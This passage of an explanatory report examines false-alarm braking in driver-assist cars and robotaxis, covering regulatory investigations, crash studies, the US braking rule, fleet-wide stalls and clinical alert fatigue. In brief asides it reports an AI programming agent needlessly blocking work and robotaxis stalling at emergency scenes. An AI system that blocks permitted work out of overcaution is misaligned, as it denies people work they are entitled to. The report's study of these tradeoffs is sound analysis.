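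Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealerships could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal. Without sensor records, it is hard to tell which events were false alarms and which were responses to something the driver had not noticed. The agency has moved both Honda cases to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and does not appear to have announced a result in either.

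A jury has meanwhile found in Honda's favour in a class action over the same braking system in some CR-Vs and Accords, according to Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that the company acknowledged the system was not flawless but argued that imperfection is not a legal defect.

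Needless braking has sometimes led to recalls. In 2021, Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars after a software update disrupted communication between two onboard chips, which could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking.

### Crashes prevented and crashes from behind

Emergency braking prevents far more crashes than these investigations attribute to its false alarms. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety measured the benefit in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017). Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars without them, and their rate of such crashes involving injuries was 56% lower.

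Cicchino estimated that equipping every US vehicle in this way would have prevented almost a million police-reported crashes in 2014. About 260 million vehicles were registered at the time, so a proportional estimate for a fleet of three million is roughly 11,000 crashes prevented a year. Even if owners had reported only one in every 100 crashes caused by needless braking in the CR-V and Accord, the true total over several years would be about 4,700.

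However, the same study found that cars with both systems were rear-ended 20% more often. Each rear-end crash involves one car that strikes and one that is struck, so the two rates start out roughly equal, and there were about two extra crashes from behind for every five that the systems prevented. That is much more harm than the complaints suggest, but false alarms didn't necessarily cause it. A car that brakes correctly for a stopped truck can also be hit from behind, and without the system it might have hit the truck.

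Newer emergency braking systems work slightly better than older ones. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from carmakers and the US government, reported in 2025 that the systems cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015–2017 and by 52% in models from 2021–2023. The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no difference in dark areas without street lighting.

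Rear-end crashes involving self-driving cars are just as hard to interpret. The NTSB reviewed 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in March 2018. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two others, passing pedestrians damaged a stopped car, and in another, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining incident, an Uber car failed to avoid a bent bicycle-lane bollard that was partly in its lane.

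The NTSB does not give the cause of any of the 25 rear-end strikes. Some of the cars may have been waiting at a red light, and others may have braked for a real hazard. The number of strikes that followed a needless stop could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 25.

To separate these causes, investigators need to know how fast the car was going, how hard it braked and what was in front of it. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and the reports include the car's speed and movement beforehand. Kai Williams (2025) examined 45 of the reported crashes in *Very Few of Waymo's Most Serious Crashes Were Waymo's Fault*. In 24 of them the Waymo car was not moving, and in another seven a vehicle rear-ended it. Sudden braking is most likely to have contributed to those seven. But a stationary car may also have stopped for no good reason. The reports do not reliably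 show whether a hazard was real, though the company's sensor recordings usually could.

### The US braking rule

The US government is still deciding how strict its emergency braking requirement should be. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarizes the standard's main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is. NHTSA expected these requirements to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

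Avoiding contact at high speed means braking earlier, when the evidence of danger is weaker. A car travelling at 31 mph that brakes at 8 metres per second squared has to start braking about 0.9 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At 62 mph, it has to start about 1.7 seconds before. An attentive driver may still be planning to change lanes at that point, so the braking that the rule requires may seem needless.

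NHTSA's final rule guards against false alarms with two tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roadworks, which can reflect radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars in the adjacent lanes. The car travels at 50 mph in both tests, and its system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking to whatever the driver applies. Braking at that limit for one second would slow the car by about 5.5 mph. A typical slowdown in the Tesla complaints, 15 mph over two seconds, averages 0.34 g and would fail, although the rule applies to emergency braking and not to cruise control.

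Both tests recreate familiar causes of false alarms, so a system can pass them and still brake for shadows. A few test runs also can't measure how often a rare error happens. A car that brakes needlessly at one in 1,000 overpasses would probably pass a test with ten, but it might still brake needlessly several times a year in normal driving.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency made only small changes. It clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test, removed superfluous wording and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The alliance's president, John Bozzella, predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".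 The alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests that it considers the existing evidence insufficient.

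Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In a statement quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group called the decision confounding while the government was speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The criticism has some merit, but a robotaxi usually has more sensors than an ordinary car, and its operator can watch the whole fleet for needless stops.

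### When a whole fleet stops

A car that stops unnecessarily delays the few people behind it, but hundreds of cars stopping for the same reason can block traffic across a city. On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stood still at intersections. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

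Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars share 20 remote staff and each request for help takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car normally asks once every two hours, the staff receive 400 requests an hour and could handle 2,400. During an outage, each car might need help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can then reach each car only once every 20 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and waits for 15. At any moment, about three quarters of the fleet is standing still.

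Asking for help is a much less dependable fallback when the cause of doubt affects every car. The intervention threshold from decision theory also has to change, because the harm from one more stopped car depends on how many have already stopped. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

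A stopped car can do the most harm at an emergency scene. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded robotaxis getting in its way more than 50 times that year. In July 2026, NHTSA warned about robotaxis interfering at emergency scenes, a few weeks after the Zoox car drove into smoke at a fire. Braking for the smoke was right, but a car that then stays put may block a hose or an ambulance. The people harmed may be inside a burning building and never see the car, so complaints from passengers and other drivers won't reveal this harm.

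### Stops that people trigger on purpose

Anyone who knows what makes a cautious car stop can trigger it deliberately. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco protested the expansion of robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which immobilized the cars until someone removed the cones. People can also stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, sometimes to harass or rob the passengers.

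Such interference is easy because the car responds to risk cues and stops before it recognizes the object. A car that waited for a confident identification might be harder to stop with a strange object, but it would also be more dangerous to a child in a strange costume. Designers can't solve the problem by having the car keep driving toward people in its way, because it can't predict who will step aside.

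Deliberate stops also make past false-alarm rates less useful for prediction, because a prank, unlike rain, can become more common once people see that it stops robotaxis. It is safer to reduce the harm after the car has stopped, for instance by letting remote staff look through its cameras, speak to the people around it and call the police. Staff could also guide it away slowly after confirming that nobody is in its path.

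### How people learn to ignore alarms

False alarms can also make true ones less effective. Someone who has checked ten alarms and found nothing has good reason to expect nothing from the eleventh, and each check takes time away from other work. Hospitals have measured this problem better than carmakers have.

Many US hospitals have used software from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays. The software raised alerts in 18% of the stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A doctor who responded to every flagged patient would have found about seven without sepsis for each one with it, and could not have relied on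 the absence of an alert to rule sepsis out.

That study measured the quality of the alerts, not how doctors reacted to them. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary care clinicians reacted to a different kind of alert, software reminders of recommended tests and treatments. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. At that rate, three extra reminders would reduce the likelihood of acceptance to about a third of its original level. Some of the decline may have been sensible, since patients who trigger many reminders often have more urgent problems. But acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, which fits the idea that clinicians learn to dismiss reminders they have seen before.

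Later evidence suggests that better alerts can keep people's attention. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System and Its Effects on Sepsis Treatment Timing* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers another sepsis system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. In a companion study, patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than other patients with alerts, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Neither study assigned patients at random, so quick confirmation may partly reflect better care overall.

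Drivers could learn to override the car's braking by reflex, which is more dangerous than ignoring a warning. People who complained about their Teslas typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the unexpected slowdown. This worked well when the road was clear, but the same reflex could override the car when it brakes for a person. No one appears to have measured how often this happens. Robotaxis could have a similar problem, because their remote staff may approve routine requests as readily as the programmers who approved dangerous commands late in a session.

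### Ways to make false alarms cheaper

Graded braking has the best support from service records. Tesla's needless slowdowns were common but usually partial, and none of the 25,900 reports involved a crash. Honda's emergency braking led to fewer complaints per car but dozens of alleged crashes. The comparison is imperfect because the cars, drivers and systems all differed, but it agrees with the calculation that the gap to the car behind shrinks in proportion to the speed lost. Gentle braking is less effective against a real hazard, so the system must still be able to brake hard as the evidence or urgency increases.

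Requiring two sensors to agree can remove many false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless scenes and each miss 1% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in only one of every million harmless scenes, but the combined system misses about 2% of hazards because either sensor can miss one. This can be well worthwhile where hazards are rare. However, the errors are seldom fully independent. Requiring agreement can also cause the system to miss a cardboard box that only the camera detects. Designers can avoid some of these misses by letting either sensor trigger gentle slowing and requiring both for an emergency stop.

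In mid-2021, Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data matched the timing of the switch, which suggests that the radar had been preventing some needless braking. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Better software may therefore make up for part of what a second sensor provides, although owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had grown used to.

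A short confirmation window can filter out errors that last only a frame or two, such as a flash of reflected light, but it does little against a shadow that looks solid for several seconds. During a 0.2-second wait, a car travels about 2 metres at 25 mph and 6 metres at 65 mph. During a full second, the length of Uber's action suppression, it travels 11 and 29 metres. There is little direct evidence from the road, since Uber reported no extra false alarms without its delay only from low-speed tests of heavily revised software. The clearest measurements come from Anthropic's programming agent, where a second check removed most needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through.

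Lower speed makes both false alarms and misses less harmful. Suppose a car needlessly brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind is following 1.5 seconds back, takes two seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard. At 65 mph, the second car hits the first at about 34 mph. At 25 mph, it hits at about 21 mph, with roughly 40% of the energy. A slower car can also watch an object for longer before it has to brake. Slowing down works best on city streets. On a freeway, a car travelling at 25 mph would itself be a hazard, so a system that often brakes needlessly at high speed may do better to stay off the freeway, as Waymo's cars currently do.
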